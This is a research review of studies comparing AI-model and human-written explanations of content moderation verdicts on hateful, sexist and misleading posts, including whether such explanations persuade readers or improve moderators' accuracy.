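The closest thing to a comparison of model and human explanations of moderation decisions is a study of sexism, *Beyond Binary Classification* (De Grazia, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2026). It compared explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, with explanations by three experts in annotating sexist content. The study used 100 short Spanish-language videos from TikTok, BitChute and YouTube, including all 51 in its collection that relied on irony or humour. Each expert wrote explanations of 35 to 50 words for 35 videos. The experts then rated human and model explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them, and skipped the videos they had written about.

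One expert rated the human texts significantly higher on relevance to the video and its label. The other two rated the model's texts slightly higher on average, but not significantly. The human texts had the higher average for informativeness in most cases, though never significantly. Informativeness was defined as useful information beyond a repetition of the content. Ratings of whether the video supported the explanation's claims did not differ significantly. The experts did not rate clarity.

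De Grazia and colleagues conclude that model explanations can be comparable in quality to those of human annotators. Three raters and 100 videos are too few to rule out a modest difference in either direction, so the caution about the 2023 informativeness result applies here too. The raters were also judging texts by close colleagues who shared their guidelines and their idea of sexism, which may have favoured the human explanations. Still, when people wrote full explanations of a set length, as they did here, models did not show the large advantage that ChatGPT had over the implied statements.

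Two explanations of similar quality can differ in what they tell the reader, as in one pair about a video that mocks the idea of male privilege. The expert's explanation gives more detail about the video, listing its arguments that men do riskier jobs, retire later and often lose custody of their children. The model's explanation mentions the irony and criticizes the video for "minimizing structural inequalities faced by women", which tells the reader more about why someone would call it sexist.

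### Recent studies without human-written texts

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have had readers rate a current model's explanations of hateful posts against human-written ones. Researchers still collect ratings of explanations, but mostly to compare two models or methods.

Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025), in *SMARTER*, had 14 crowd workers choose between two small models' explanations on clarity and other criteria. The posts came from HateXplain, and the models were given the correct labels. The workers had no significant preference on hateful or offensive posts, but strongly preferred one model's explanations for normal posts. Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues (2026), in *RAGing Against Misogyny*, tested whether an 8-billion-parameter Llama model explains veiled misogyny better when given access to Wikipedia, a slang dictionary or feminist books. Two of the researchers rated the explanations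 without knowing which system had produced them, and preferred those that drew on outside sources. The English posts came from the Social Bias Inference Corpus and Latent Hatred, so human-written statements of what the posts implied were available for comparison, though they would have been as weak a baseline as they were in 2023.

A model explanation's score is hard to interpret without a human-written explanation to compare it with. In *ExPO-HM* (2025), three crowd workers per example rated how well a model's reasoning helped them understand why a meme was hateful or harmless. The new method scored 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the older one 1.6. That is a clear improvement, but a person's explanation of the same memes might have scored 2 or 3.5. In *Demystifying Hateful Content* (2025), three students rated a model's interpretations of 150 hateful memes for clarity, accuracy and other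 qualities, and most scored above 3 out of 5. Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, had people evaluate three models' explanations of why tweets were censored in five countries, again with no human-written explanations among them. The 18 annotators in *Explain the Flag* also rated only model-written texts. Their written comments indicate that some explanations exaggerated how toxic a post was, a weakness that a clarity score would miss.

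Some studies include human texts but do not test whether they are better or worse than a model's. *Learn Before You Judge* (2026) has a prompt for scoring explanations of hateful memes on informativeness, readability, soundness and persuasiveness. The prompt includes a human explanation as the reference and an instruction to judge how well the model's version matches it in meaning. As with BLEURT, a model's text can't be rated above the human one this way. *A Matter of Perspective(s)* (2025) contrasts people's arguments with GPT-3's on whether everyday situations are sexist. Its researchers screened the responses for whether each contained a reason, but not for how good the reason was.

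### Rumours

Some studies of false or misleading posts compare full explanations written by models and by humans. In *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a system that judges rumours partly by how people reply to them. ChatGPT explained whether each reply supported, denied or questioned the rumour, and human experts wrote explanations for the same material. Six annotators rated texts about ten rumours on a scale from 1 to 5.

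| Quality | ChatGPT | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 3.76 | 4.16 |
| Readability | 4.35 | 4.36 |
| Soundness | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Informativeness | 4.13 | 3.81 |
| Persuasiveness | 4.12 | 3.67 |

Readability, the quality closest to clarity, was practically the same for ChatGPT's texts and the experts'. ChatGPT's were more informative and persuasive, while the experts' were more concise. In 2023, by contrast, the model led on clarity but had no demonstrable lead on informativeness. This reversal is roughly what one would expect if the extra length of a model's text adds information and the 2023 clarity gap came from the clipped format of the human explanations.

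ChatGPT's largest lead over the experts is in persuasiveness, at 0.45 points, although the raters found its reasoning hardly any sounder. This is worrying because the explanations are meant to help people judge a post. In one case that Yang and colleagues examined closely, ChatGPT mistook people asking for evidence of a rumour for people supporting it.

Ten rumours are too few for a firm conclusion. Yang and colleagues report no significance tests or measure of how much the scores varied, so one or two unusual rumours could account for much of a gap of 0.3 or 0.4 points.

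### Community Notes on X

The largest comparison took place on a live platform, X, where users can write short notes with sources to correct or add context to misleading posts. Other users rate each note, and an algorithm shows it to everyone if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, this system, called Community Notes, has also accepted notes by AI writers. Notes have to say in a few sentences what is wrong with a post, though they don't explain decisions to remove one.

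For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. One model, Grok-4-fast, searched for evidence, and another, GPT-5-mini, decided whether a note was needed and wrote it. Li and Bakker compared the AI writer's 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings by 42,521 people.

| | Model notes | Human notes |
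|---|---|---|
| Reached "helpful" status | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Reached "not helpful" status | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Mean length in words | 35.8 | 26.9 |
| Tagged "clear" | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| Tagged "important context" | 66.3% | 65.4% |
| Tagged "good sources" | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Tagged "note not needed" | 36.6% | 25.7% |

Human notes reached "helpful" status more often, but people could write a note as soon as they saw a post, while an AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged it. On posts that had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes collect more ratings, and the algorithm holds down the scores of notes with few ratings, so a good note that arrives late can miss "helpful" status because too few people rated it.

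Li and Bakker tried to get around this in two ways. First, they analysed individual ratings, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Politically neutral raters scored the model's notes about 0.10 higher than human ones. The difference was nearly as large among left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Second, they recalculated the notes' scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The model's notes again scored higher, 0.21 to 0.18 on the algorithm's own scale, a small but statistically significant difference.

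The advantage looks even smaller when the same person rated both kinds of note on one post. In 71% of those cases, the person gave both notes the same rating. In the rest, the person rated the model's note higher 54% of the time. This comparison may still be biased, because X labels AI-written notes, and the label could have raised or lowered their ratings. People may also have learned the facts from one note before rating the other, and Li and Bakker could not tell which they had read first.

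The same share of raters called the model's notes and the human notes clear, although the model's were a third longer and scored at a tenth-grade reading level on a standard formula, compared with about seventh grade for the human notes. Only people who found a note at least somewhat helpful could tag it as clear. Those who were less satisfied could tag it as hard to understand, and they did so about equally often for both kinds, at 8.8% and 9.5%. Tags are a cruder measure than a seven-point scale, so they could have missed a small difference. Still, there is no sign of the clarity gap found in 2023 when people write full sentences for readers rather than fragments for a dataset.

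The model's notes did better on sources and neutral wording, and worse on whether the post needed a note. Li and Bakker found that the model often treated jokes, satire and personal opinions as factual claims and corrected them. Raters could give such a note full marks for clarity and still consider it unnecessary.

Later figures for X as a whole favour AI writers more strongly. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14.1% of AI-written notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 9.0% of human ones, in data up to May 2026. This was even though AI notes had a median of 12 raters and human notes had 23. But these figures cover all posts, so AI and human writers may have chosen cases of different difficulty.

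De and colleagues also studied notes that an AI drafts and then revises after suggestions from users. Revision improved the notes, but only 1.8% of them reached "helpful" status. A likely reason is that the median note had five raters, while a note effectively needs ten ratings to qualify.

The AI notes that people see on X have also been filtered much more heavily than human ones. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the platform's own AI writer, which they built, in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. In June 2026 it produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached "helpful" status. One of its two writing models had extra training on notes that users had found helpful in the past. Each model could draft up to three notes per post. A classifier then picked the best draft from each model, and further models checked those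 drafts for reasons to reject them. The system submitted a note for only 12% to 30% of the posts it had drafted notes for, depending on the demand for notes on the post. It then deleted notes that did badly with their first few raters.

X also limits how many notes an AI writer may submit if its earlier ones did poorly, and Miller and colleagues point out that this forces large AI writers to outperform the average human. The success rates therefore compare the model's best drafts, after weaker ones have been discarded, with whatever people chose to post. A platform that can easily generate and discard drafts may reasonably care most about the ones it keeps. But a user whose post is removed will usually get the model's first attempt at an explanation, and these figures don't show how that would compare with what a moderator would have written.

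## A clear explanation can support a wrong verdict

ChatGPT's second and third answers about the Identity Evropa tweet are both easy to follow, but they give opposite verdicts on whether the tweet is hateful. At least one of them is therefore a clear explanation of a wrong verdict.

Whether a verdict is correct depends on the post and the rules, not on how clear or persuasive the explanation is. Clarity could still help identify correct verdicts if models explained wrong verdicts noticeably less clearly than right ones. Researchers have tested this mostly by asking models to argue for verdicts or answers that the researchers consider wrong.

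### Arguing for both verdicts

For their GPT-3 survey on hate speech, Wang and colleagues drew 100 tweets from HateXplain. All three of the dataset's annotators had labeled 25 of the tweets "normal" and another 25 "hateful", while the annotators had disagreed about the other 50. The researchers treated the majority label as correct.

GPT-3 explained why each tweet was hateful and, separately, why it was not. It wrote each explanation twice, once in reply to a plain request and once after the words "Let's think step-by-step". Another prompt asked only for the tweet's context and didn't mention hatefulness. Every prompt included four sample explanations for GPT-3 to imitate, which the researchers had picked for qualities such as fluency and persuasiveness.

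The experiment had eight conditions, ranging from no explanation to two opposing ones. Three respondents rated each tweet in each condition, for a total of 2,400 respondents. They scored the tweet from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful), and those who saw an explanation also scored its quality. The table gives their scores for the plain explanations of tweets labelled "normal", for which the argument for "hateful" was wrong.

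| Quality (1–5) | Argues "hateful" | Argues "not hateful" |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 3.91 | 3.33 |
| Informativeness | 3.65 | 3.21 |
| Soundness | 3.49 | 3.14 |
| Persuasiveness | 3.37 | 3.03 |

For the normal tweets, the argument for the wrong verdict, "hateful", scored higher on every quality. Respondents also preferred the argument for "hateful" for the hateful tweets, by a wider margin. A platform that trusted the better-rated explanation would tend to call both kinds of tweet hateful. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the normal tweets contain slurs that the annotators excused because of the context, which makes "not hateful" harder to argue.

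The explanations also changed how hateful people found the tweets.

| Explanation shown | Mean hatefulness, "normal" tweets | Mean hatefulness, "hateful" tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Plain, "hateful" | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Plain, "not hateful" | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Plain, both | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Step by step, "hateful" | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| Step by step, "not hateful" | 2.69 | 3.81 |
| Step by step, both | 3.13 | 4.11 |
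| Context only | 2.82 | 4.05 |

Normal tweets scored 3.64 when people read a plain explanation arguing that they were hateful, and 2.73 when it argued that they were not. That difference of 0.91 points is larger than the 0.80-point difference between normal and hateful tweets when people saw no explanation. Normal tweets with an argument for "hateful" even scored slightly higher than hateful tweets with an argument against it, which scored 3.57.

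The step-by-step explanations did less harm. They moved ratings significantly only towards the dataset's label. Those arguing for the wrong verdict moved ratings by 0.09 and 0.15 points, which could be chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had to invent convoluted arguments to defend a wrong verdict at length, and that readers didn't accept them. This is mildly encouraging for explanations that set out their steps, since a reader can check each one. However, the persuasiveness scores did not show this difference for the normal tweets, where respondents rated the step-by-step arguments for "hateful" and "not hateful" almost equally, at 3.27 and 3.21.

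Even a description that took no side could influence people. The context-only texts significantly lowered the mean hatefulness rating of the normal tweets, from 3.16 to 2.82. (The paper gives the difference as 0.24, but the two means are 0.34 apart.) Many of these texts only summarised the tweet, and respondents rated them poorly.

### How many verdicts changed

Wang and colleagues report that explanations caused people to "misclassify" roughly 20% of tweets. They counted scores of 1 or 2 as "not hateful" and 4 or 5 as "hateful", and took the majority view of a tweet's three respondents as its verdict. A tweet was misclassified if this verdict differed from that of the three people who had seen no explanation.

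The 20% therefore measures how often the verdict changed, and some of those changes may not be errors. If the first three people, without an explanation, wrongly judged a normal tweet hateful and an explanation led the next three to the correct verdict, that would also count as a misclassification. This probably happened with quite a few tweets, because normal tweets averaged 3.16 without an explanation, slightly above the middle of the scale.

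Some verdicts would also have changed without any explanation, because different people rated the tweets each time. Suppose 80% of people would give the same verdict on each tweet. The chance that a majority of three gives that verdict is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90. Two separate groups of three would then disagree on 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 ≈ 0.18, or nearly a fifth of tweets. Actual agreement may have been lower than 80%, since half the tweets in the sample had divided the original annotators. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the round without explanations, which would have measured this background rate.

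The tweet about banning Nazis shows the problem. Three people who saw no explanation scored it 2, 2 and 4, so the verdict was "not hateful". Three others read GPT-3's argument that the tweet plays down Nazi ideology and scored it 4, 1 and 4, so the verdict was "hateful". They rated the argument only 2.0 out of 5 for persuasiveness. It may still have influenced them, or the second group may just have included two people who would have found the tweet hateful without it.

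The shifts in mean hatefulness are better evidence that explanations sway people. Chance differences between groups would largely average out over a set of tweets, and the significant shifts were all toward the argument people had read.

### Showing both sides

When people saw arguments for both verdicts, the mean hatefulness scores stayed close to those given without an explanation. Many individual verdicts still changed after the plain pair of arguments, but fewer did after the step-by-step pair, which Wang and colleagues consider the more promising method.

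The step-by-step pairs averaged 173 words, compared with 75 for the plain pairs and 28 for the context-only texts. Some of the step-by-step pairs did not fit on one phone screen, and 69 of the 300 people who rated tweets with them never scrolled down. The argument for "hateful" came first, so some of the 69 may have read only that side. Excluding these 69 people further reduced the number of changed verdicts. Part of that reduction may have come from removing careless respondents, who would have given erratic scores whatever they read. However, moderators with long queues may also leave part of a long explanation unread.

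*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested two-sided explanations on hard science and mathematics problems. Participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each saw eight answers from an AI model, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every answer they judged correctly.

| Explanation | Rated helpful | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
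|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| For the answer only | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| For and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People found the one-sided explanations more helpful but accepted more wrong answers with them. Those who saw both sides accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than those who saw no explanation. But each condition had 25 people, so each figure for wrong answers is based on about 100 judgements, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

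Participants accepted fewer right answers with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones. In the GPT-3 survey, showing both sides cancelled both the helpful effect of a correct argument and the harmful effect of a wrong one, leaving people roughly where they had started.

### When ChatGPT disagreed with the dataset

In the GPT-3 survey, the researchers chose which verdict the model should defend, whereas Huang and colleagues studied verdicts that ChatGPT had reached itself. They took the 159 tweets for which ChatGPT's three answers combined to "not hateful" or "uncertain", although Latent Hatred classes them all as implicit hate. The Identity Evropa tweet counts as uncertain because it received one yes, one no and one unclear.

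Mechanical Turk workers judged whether these tweets were hateful. For each tweet, three workers saw only the tweet, three saw it with the human-written implied statement, and three saw it with an explanation by ChatGPT that matched its combined verdict. A vote of "hateful" counted as +1, "not hateful" as −1 and "not sure" as 0, and the tweet's score in each condition was the average of the three votes. The last column below converts these averages into percentages, assuming nobody voted "not sure".

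| What workers saw | Mean score | Implied share voting "hateful" |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | −0.41 | 30% |
| Tweet and ChatGPT's explanation | −0.52 | 24% |
| Tweet and human-written statement | +0.29 | 65% |

The human text moved the mean by 0.70 points, to 0.29, and ChatGPT's moved it by 0.11, to −0.52. Yet Huang and colleagues describe the human text as "not as convincing" because 0.29 is closer to zero than −0.52 is. That reasoning compares the final means and ignores how far each text moved readers. ChatGPT had less room to influence people, since most already agreed with it. But its explanations moved the mean only about a fifth of the way to −1, while the human statements moved it halfway to +1.

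The paper reports t(316) = −13.75 for the drop from −0.41 to −0.52, which cannot be right. With 159 tweets in each condition, t is the gap divided by s × √(2/159), where s is the standard deviation of the tweets' scores. A gap of 0.11 would give a t of magnitude 13.75 only if s were 0.07. But each score is an average of three such votes, so it must be a multiple of one third, and scores restricted in this way with these means have a standard deviation of at least 0.14. Even allowing for rounding, t could not exceed about 7 in magnitude.

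A realistic value is much lower. If every vote was yes or no and workers were equally divided over all the tweets, s would be about 0.5, which gives:

- tweet only against ChatGPT's explanation: 0.11 ÷ (0.510 × 0.112) ≈ 1.9
- ChatGPT's explanation against the human statement: 0.81 ÷ (0.524 × 0.112) ≈ 13.8

The reported figure is therefore probably for the second comparison. On these assumptions, the first comparison just misses the usual threshold for significance, so the claim that ChatGPT's explanations "reinforce" readers' opinions has much weaker support than the paper suggests. The human statements clearly did have an effect.

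In this experiment, raters found ChatGPT's explanations clearer on average, but the human-written statements changed far more minds. The human-written statement "Non-white people are enemies" contains no argument, but it alerts the reader that the tweet may have a hidden meaning. It is also hateful in itself, so some workers may have judged the statement instead of the tweet. Whether the human-written statements corrected or misled people depends on whether the 159 tweets really were hateful.

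### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, asked models to defend wrong answers to 500 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, using the second-best answer to each question. Raters scored how convincing each answer was before and after reading the model's explanation. GPT-4's explanations raised the average score from 2.96 to 3.53 on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude's raised it by only 0.06 and GPT-3.5's by only 0.10, though all three increases were significant.

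The scores before reading should have been about the same for all three models, since raters had not yet seen any explanation. Instead they ranged from 2.96 to 3.74, a larger gap than the change after reading any explanation. Raters evidently used the scale differently from one test to the next, so the larger rise for GPT-4 doesn't prove that it was the most persuasive. Some of the "wrong" answers were also quite reasonable. For example, GPT-3.5 was assigned to defend "trouble" as the answer to a question about what the government sometimes has too much of.

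Raters gave GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness. But an explanation can be accurate in every sentence and still support a wrong answer by leaving things out. When Ajwani and colleagues had another model check 100 of GPT-4's explanations for persuasive techniques, it found selective evidence in 79. In a moderation example, GPT-3 argued that the tweet about banning Nazis was hateful and added that Nazi ideology had caused millions of deaths, which is true but irrelevant to whether the tweet was hateful.

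The prompt instructed these models to be convincing and not to acknowledge that other answers were possible. Ordinary explanations can mislead too, as Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Their 320 participants judged from a few facts whether a person had a high income or whether a student would pass a class. All of them saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation. They followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and their accuracy did not improve. The extremely persuasive style produced no such increase in how often people followed the prediction.

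People without AI experience may be especially easy to sway. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice and then saw an AI suggestion. When the suggestion differed from their choice and came with a written explanation, participants without AI experience switched to it 76.7% of the time if they had been wrong and the AI was right, and 73.3% of the time if they had been right and the AI was wrong.

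The raters in *Explain the Flag* were harder to mislead, since they gave explanations of wrong verdicts lower scores for content, though not always for fluency. They worked with organisations concerned with hate speech, digital rights and online safety, and had labelled the test posts themselves. The paper gives no separate averages for explanations of wrong verdicts, but the results by language fit this pattern. About 8% of the English posts and 25% of the Greek posts that the Claude-based system flagged were false alarms. Its average content score was 4.24 in English and 3.35 in Greek, while its fluency score fell less, from 4.66 to 4.12. Claude's weaker Greek may account for part of both drops.

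Explanations of wrong verdicts also tended to include extra, sometimes irrelevant, details to justify the decision. But wordiness does not reliably indicate a wrong verdict, since it was also the most common complaint about the French explanations, where only about 4% of Claude's flags were false alarms. These raters had formed their own opinions of the posts, so they may have marked down any explanation whose verdict they rejected. A moderator who sees the explanation before forming an opinion may be less critical.

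### When the label is wrong

In most of this research on hate speech, a wrong verdict is one that contradicts the dataset's label. But people disagree about what is hateful, and labels contain mistakes. *HateXScore* argues that if a model gives good reasons for rejecting a label, the label may need correcting.

Specialists reviewed HateXplain labels that a classifier had contradicted and considered more than half of them problematic. The GPT-3 survey used labels from the same dataset. *Explain the Flag* relabelled all its posts because many of the original labels didn't fit the United Nations definition of hate speech it had adopted. Some English posts had been labelled "not hateful" even though they clearly insulted people for who they were.

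Newer models' labels still differ from human labels fairly often. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), GPT-5-mini gave a different label from the human annotators on 13.6% of texts. In 748 of those 1,066 cases, it labelled a text hateful that the annotators had considered harmless. Some of these may be labelling errors, but *Lost in Moderation* (2025) also describes how moderation systems can wrongly block harmless posts, including posts about disability.

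*HateXScore* offers a way to find the disagreements in which the model deserves a hearing. It averages four scores for each explanation:

- whether the explanation states a verdict
- how much the model's estimate changes when someone masks the words that the explanation quotes
- whether the explanation names a protected group
- whether the verdict is consistent with the quoted words and the named group

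Three people with moderation experience then judged posts on which GPT-4o had contradicted the label. They sided with GPT-4o 74.8% of the time when its explanation scored above 0.5 out of 1, and with the label 77.3% of the time when the explanation scored 0.5 or less.

The raters had read GPT-4o's reasoning before giving their own verdicts, so this result may not show that good explanations expose bad labels. High-scoring explanations may just have been more persuasive. The raters may also have leaned towards "hateful" whichever side proposed it. It is easier to quote an offensive word and name a group when arguing that a post is hateful, so high scores may be more common when the model's verdict is "hateful". Separate results for the two verdicts would help to settle this.

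Three explanations with a perfect score of 1.0 show what the method cannot detect. In each case the label was "not hateful" and the model's verdict was "hateful":

- The first post is "hate white people". Here the model seems to be right and the label an oversight.
- The second is "Calling white trash is an insult to styrofoam! The Klan is despicable." The model treated "white trash" as an attack on White people, but the writer is insulting the Ku Klux Klan, so the label is easier to defend.
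- In the third, someone complains about people lying before noon and refers to them with a variant of a racial slur that many Black people use among themselves. Without knowing who wrote it, nobody can be sure.

The score measures whether the quoted words affect the model's estimate, not whether they should. If a model gives too much weight to a slur, masking the slur will change its estimate sharply, so an explanation that quotes the slur will score high.

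### Telling persuasion from correction

To check whether an explanation has exposed a bad label, moderators can apply the written rule to the post before they see any explanation. If they already agree with the model, the label is probably wrong. If they agree with the label until they read the model's explanation, the explanation could have either informed or misled them.

The 159 disputed tweets provide some evidence of this kind. Workers who saw only the tweet mostly voted "not hateful", so ChatGPT's explanations cannot have influenced their votes. But three lay people per tweet are a weak test, and they could easily have missed coded language. Someone who has never heard of Identity Evropa is unlikely to recognise what the tweet promotes.

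Researchers could give some readers only the relevant fact, that Identity Evropa is a white-nationalist group, and others the full explanation. If the fact alone changes readers' verdicts, the explanation gave them information they needed. If only the full explanation changes their verdicts, the cause is probably its wording or its stated verdict. Someone other than the model also needs to check the facts.

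Another useful test is to give different readers equally well-written arguments for opposite verdicts. If readers follow whichever argument they get, their agreement is weak evidence about the post. Readers of plain explanations did this in the GPT-3 survey, where ratings of normal tweets moved up by 0.48 or down by 0.43, depending on the side the explanation took. Step-by-step explanations moved ratings of the same tweets down by 0.47 but up by only 0.09, as one would expect if readers were checking the arguments against the tweet.

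Comparing clear cases with contested ones would show how much of this affects whether people reach the correct verdict. If an explanation changes people's minds about a tweet that all three annotators considered normal, it has probably misled them, but if the annotators disagreed about the tweet, either verdict may be defensible. Wang and colleagues had 25 unanimous tweets of each kind, but their published averages combine these with the contested tweets.

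## Whether explanations help people judge posts better

An explanation is useful if people judge posts better with it than without it. According to Kath and colleagues, explanations for moderators are mainly meant to make their judgements faster, more accurate and more consistent. People's own reasons for their judgements matter too, since moderators often have to justify a decision to a user, and users have to say why they are reporting a post.

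To measure usefulness, researchers need a group of people who judge the same posts without the explanation, and they need to know which verdicts to count as correct. Then

gain in accuracy = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

An explanation can be clear without helping a moderator. "This post compares immigrants to parasites" is a clear explanation of the post "immigrants are parasites", but no moderator needs it. ChatGPT's higher clarity ratings in 2023 therefore don't show whether its explanations would have helped anyone moderate. A change in people's verdicts doesn't show that an explanation helped either, since Wang and colleagues found that explanations could move verdicts in either direction.

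### Expert explanations against GPT-3.5's

In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's explanations help as much as an expert's. They had 454 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States act as moderators and judge the same 30 posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus. Ten of the posts were easy. A toxicity classifier had misclassified the other 20, of which ten were subtly toxic and ten were harmless but looked toxic, often because of swearing. Workers could allow a post, treat it leniently, put a warning on it or block it. The first two choices counted as "not toxic" and the last two as "toxic".

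One group of workers saw only the posts. Another also saw which group GPT-3.5 had labeled as each post's target. A third group saw GPT-3.5's full explanation, and a fourth saw an explanation the researchers had written together. For a toxic post, the full explanation gave the target and the implied stereotype. For a harmless one, it gave a reason such as "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate". GPT-3.5 had to classify the post as offensive or not before it wrote the explanation, so a wrong classification led to a wrong explanation. Workers didn't see the classification, but they could usually guess it from the explanation.

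| Posts | GPT-3.5's explanations that were correct | Workers' accuracy, no explanation | Workers' accuracy, GPT-3.5's explanation | Workers' accuracy, experts' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, toxic | 60% | 56.9% | 56.4% | 64.1% |
| Hard, not toxic | 90% | 72.4% | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Easy | 100% | about 98% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| All 30 | 83.3% | 75.7% | 77.4% | 80.4% |

Zhang and colleagues report gains from the experts' explanations of 7.2 points on the hard toxic posts, 7.7 on the hard harmless ones and 4.7 overall. The figures for workers without an explanation come from subtracting these gains.

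GPT-3.5's explanations helped people to leave harmless posts alone but didn't help them to catch subtle prejudice, which was the explanations' main purpose. On hard harmless posts, the gain was 5.3 points. On hard toxic posts, the table implies a change of −0.5 points (56.4 − 56.9), which is practically nothing. The paper's abstract lists a gain of 2.4 points for hard toxic posts, but that is exactly the average of the two changes, so the figure seems to cover both sets of hard posts. Across both sets, the gain from the experts' explanations was about 7.5 points.

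The average combines large effects in both directions. Without an explanation, about 40% of workers flagged a post that denigrated transgender people. With GPT-3.5's explanation, about 60% did, slightly more than with the experts'. On another toxic post, GPT-3.5 wrongly called the text harmless, and accuracy fell from 55.4% to 39.8%. GPT-3.5 got four of the ten hard toxic posts wrong. If all four mistakes lowered accuracy by as much as this one, its six correct explanations must have raised accuracy by an average of nearly 10 points to produce an overall average change of −0.5.

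Only the experts' explanations improved the workers' accuracy on posts with subtle stereotypes, but the workers did not notice the difference. In a survey afterwards, 77.1% of those who had seen GPT-3.5's explanations agreed that they had become more aware of subtle stereotypes, compared with 78.1% of those who had seen the experts'.

Explanations also slowed workers down. The median worker spent 10.6 seconds on a post without an explanation and about 15 seconds with either kind of full explanation. Reading may not be the main reason, because workers who saw only the name of the target group, a word or two, took 14.6 seconds. They seem to have had to work out for themselves why the group was named. These workers were also the most likely to find the task mentally demanding, and their accuracy did not improve.

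The expert-written explanations had an advantage in this study. The researchers who wrote them also chose the hard posts and decided which verdicts were correct, so their explanations were bound to be 100% correct by that standard. Some of those verdicts are debatable. For example, a joke about incest in Alabama counts as toxic, while one in which Jesus's favourite gun is a nail gun does not. Workers who were more liberal agreed with the verdicts more often than conservative workers did, so the study's accuracy scores may partly measure agreement with the researchers' outlook.

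The sample of posts is also very small. With 454 participants, the study gives a good idea of how people respond to these 30 posts, but each hard post makes up a tenth of its set, and ten different posts might have produced quite different gains. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a current model would probably recognise more of the subtle stereotypes but may make different mistakes. When GPT-5-mini disagreed with human labels in *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, it had usually called a harmless text hateful. Explanations of such verdicts could reduce accuracy on the harmless posts, where GPT-3.5's explanations helped most.

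### Professional moderators

Crowd workers have to learn the rules during the experiment, whereas professional moderators already know them and have less to gain from explanations. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (*Explainability and Hate Speech*, 2024) studied 25 experienced moderators at Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 posts: 800 with no explanation, 800 with a "generic" explanation and 800 with a "structured" one.

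The generic explanation was the text of the rule that the post supposedly broke, so it was the same for every post that broke that rule. The structured explanation highlighted and labelled parts of the post. In "immigrants are parasites", for instance, it would mark "immigrants" as the target and as a protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

| | Generic | Structured |
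|---|---|---|
| Change in time per post | +0.02 seconds | −1.34 seconds |
| Moderators who became faster | 20% | 36% |
| Moderators who became slower | 28% | 12% |
| Moderators who always used the explanations | 8% | 60% |
| Moderators who ignored them | 12% | 8% |
| Moderators who preferred this kind | 8% | 84% |

The moderators took an average of 18.14 seconds per post, and the structured explanations saved them 7.4% of their time. That comes to 22 minutes over 1,000 posts, or about five hours of work. The generic explanations saved no time, and 80% of the moderators looked at them only when in doubt. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy.

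The structured explanations made no significant difference to speed for about half the moderators. The three who were slower with them had all started with them, while still getting used to posts that differed in slang and topic from their usual work. The time saved could therefore be a little larger once moderators are used to the posts.

The study shows that the form of an explanation matters, but it doesn't show that a model can write a useful one. The explanations came from a human-annotated dataset because the best model then available for producing structured explanations scored only 53%. Calabrese and colleagues added mistakes to make the test realistic. One tenth of the posts were harmless but came with an explanation of why they broke the rules, and another tenth broke the rules but had the wrong explanation. The moderators complained about the errors they spotted, even though real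 systems were much less accurate.

None of the moderators saw a free-text explanation written about the specific post, so it is unclear whether one would have made them faster or slower. A label on a phrase shows a trained moderator where to look and which part of the rule to check. A paragraph may contain the same information, but the moderator has to find it. That would fit the *BIASX* results, where crowd workers took about four seconds longer per post with free text. But those workers were also far less practised than the moderators, and the posts were harder.

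Labels can also improve accuracy when readers have more to learn. *Hate Explained* reports a user study of 100 people in which labels naming the intent behind a post significantly improved moderators' accuracy. With these labels, participants beat automatic classifiers by 12.9%.

### What AI researchers expected and what they saw

In *Is Explanation All You Need?*, Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024) asked 15 AI researchers how useful and trustworthy they would find a system that explains its verdicts on abusive language, compared with one that gives only the verdict. They then spent up to an hour reading posts with explanations by several language models and answered the same questions again. On average, their usefulness ratings fell by 47.78% and their trustworthiness ratings by 64.32%. More than half had initially given the highest score for usefulness, but the most common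 score after the exercise was the second lowest.

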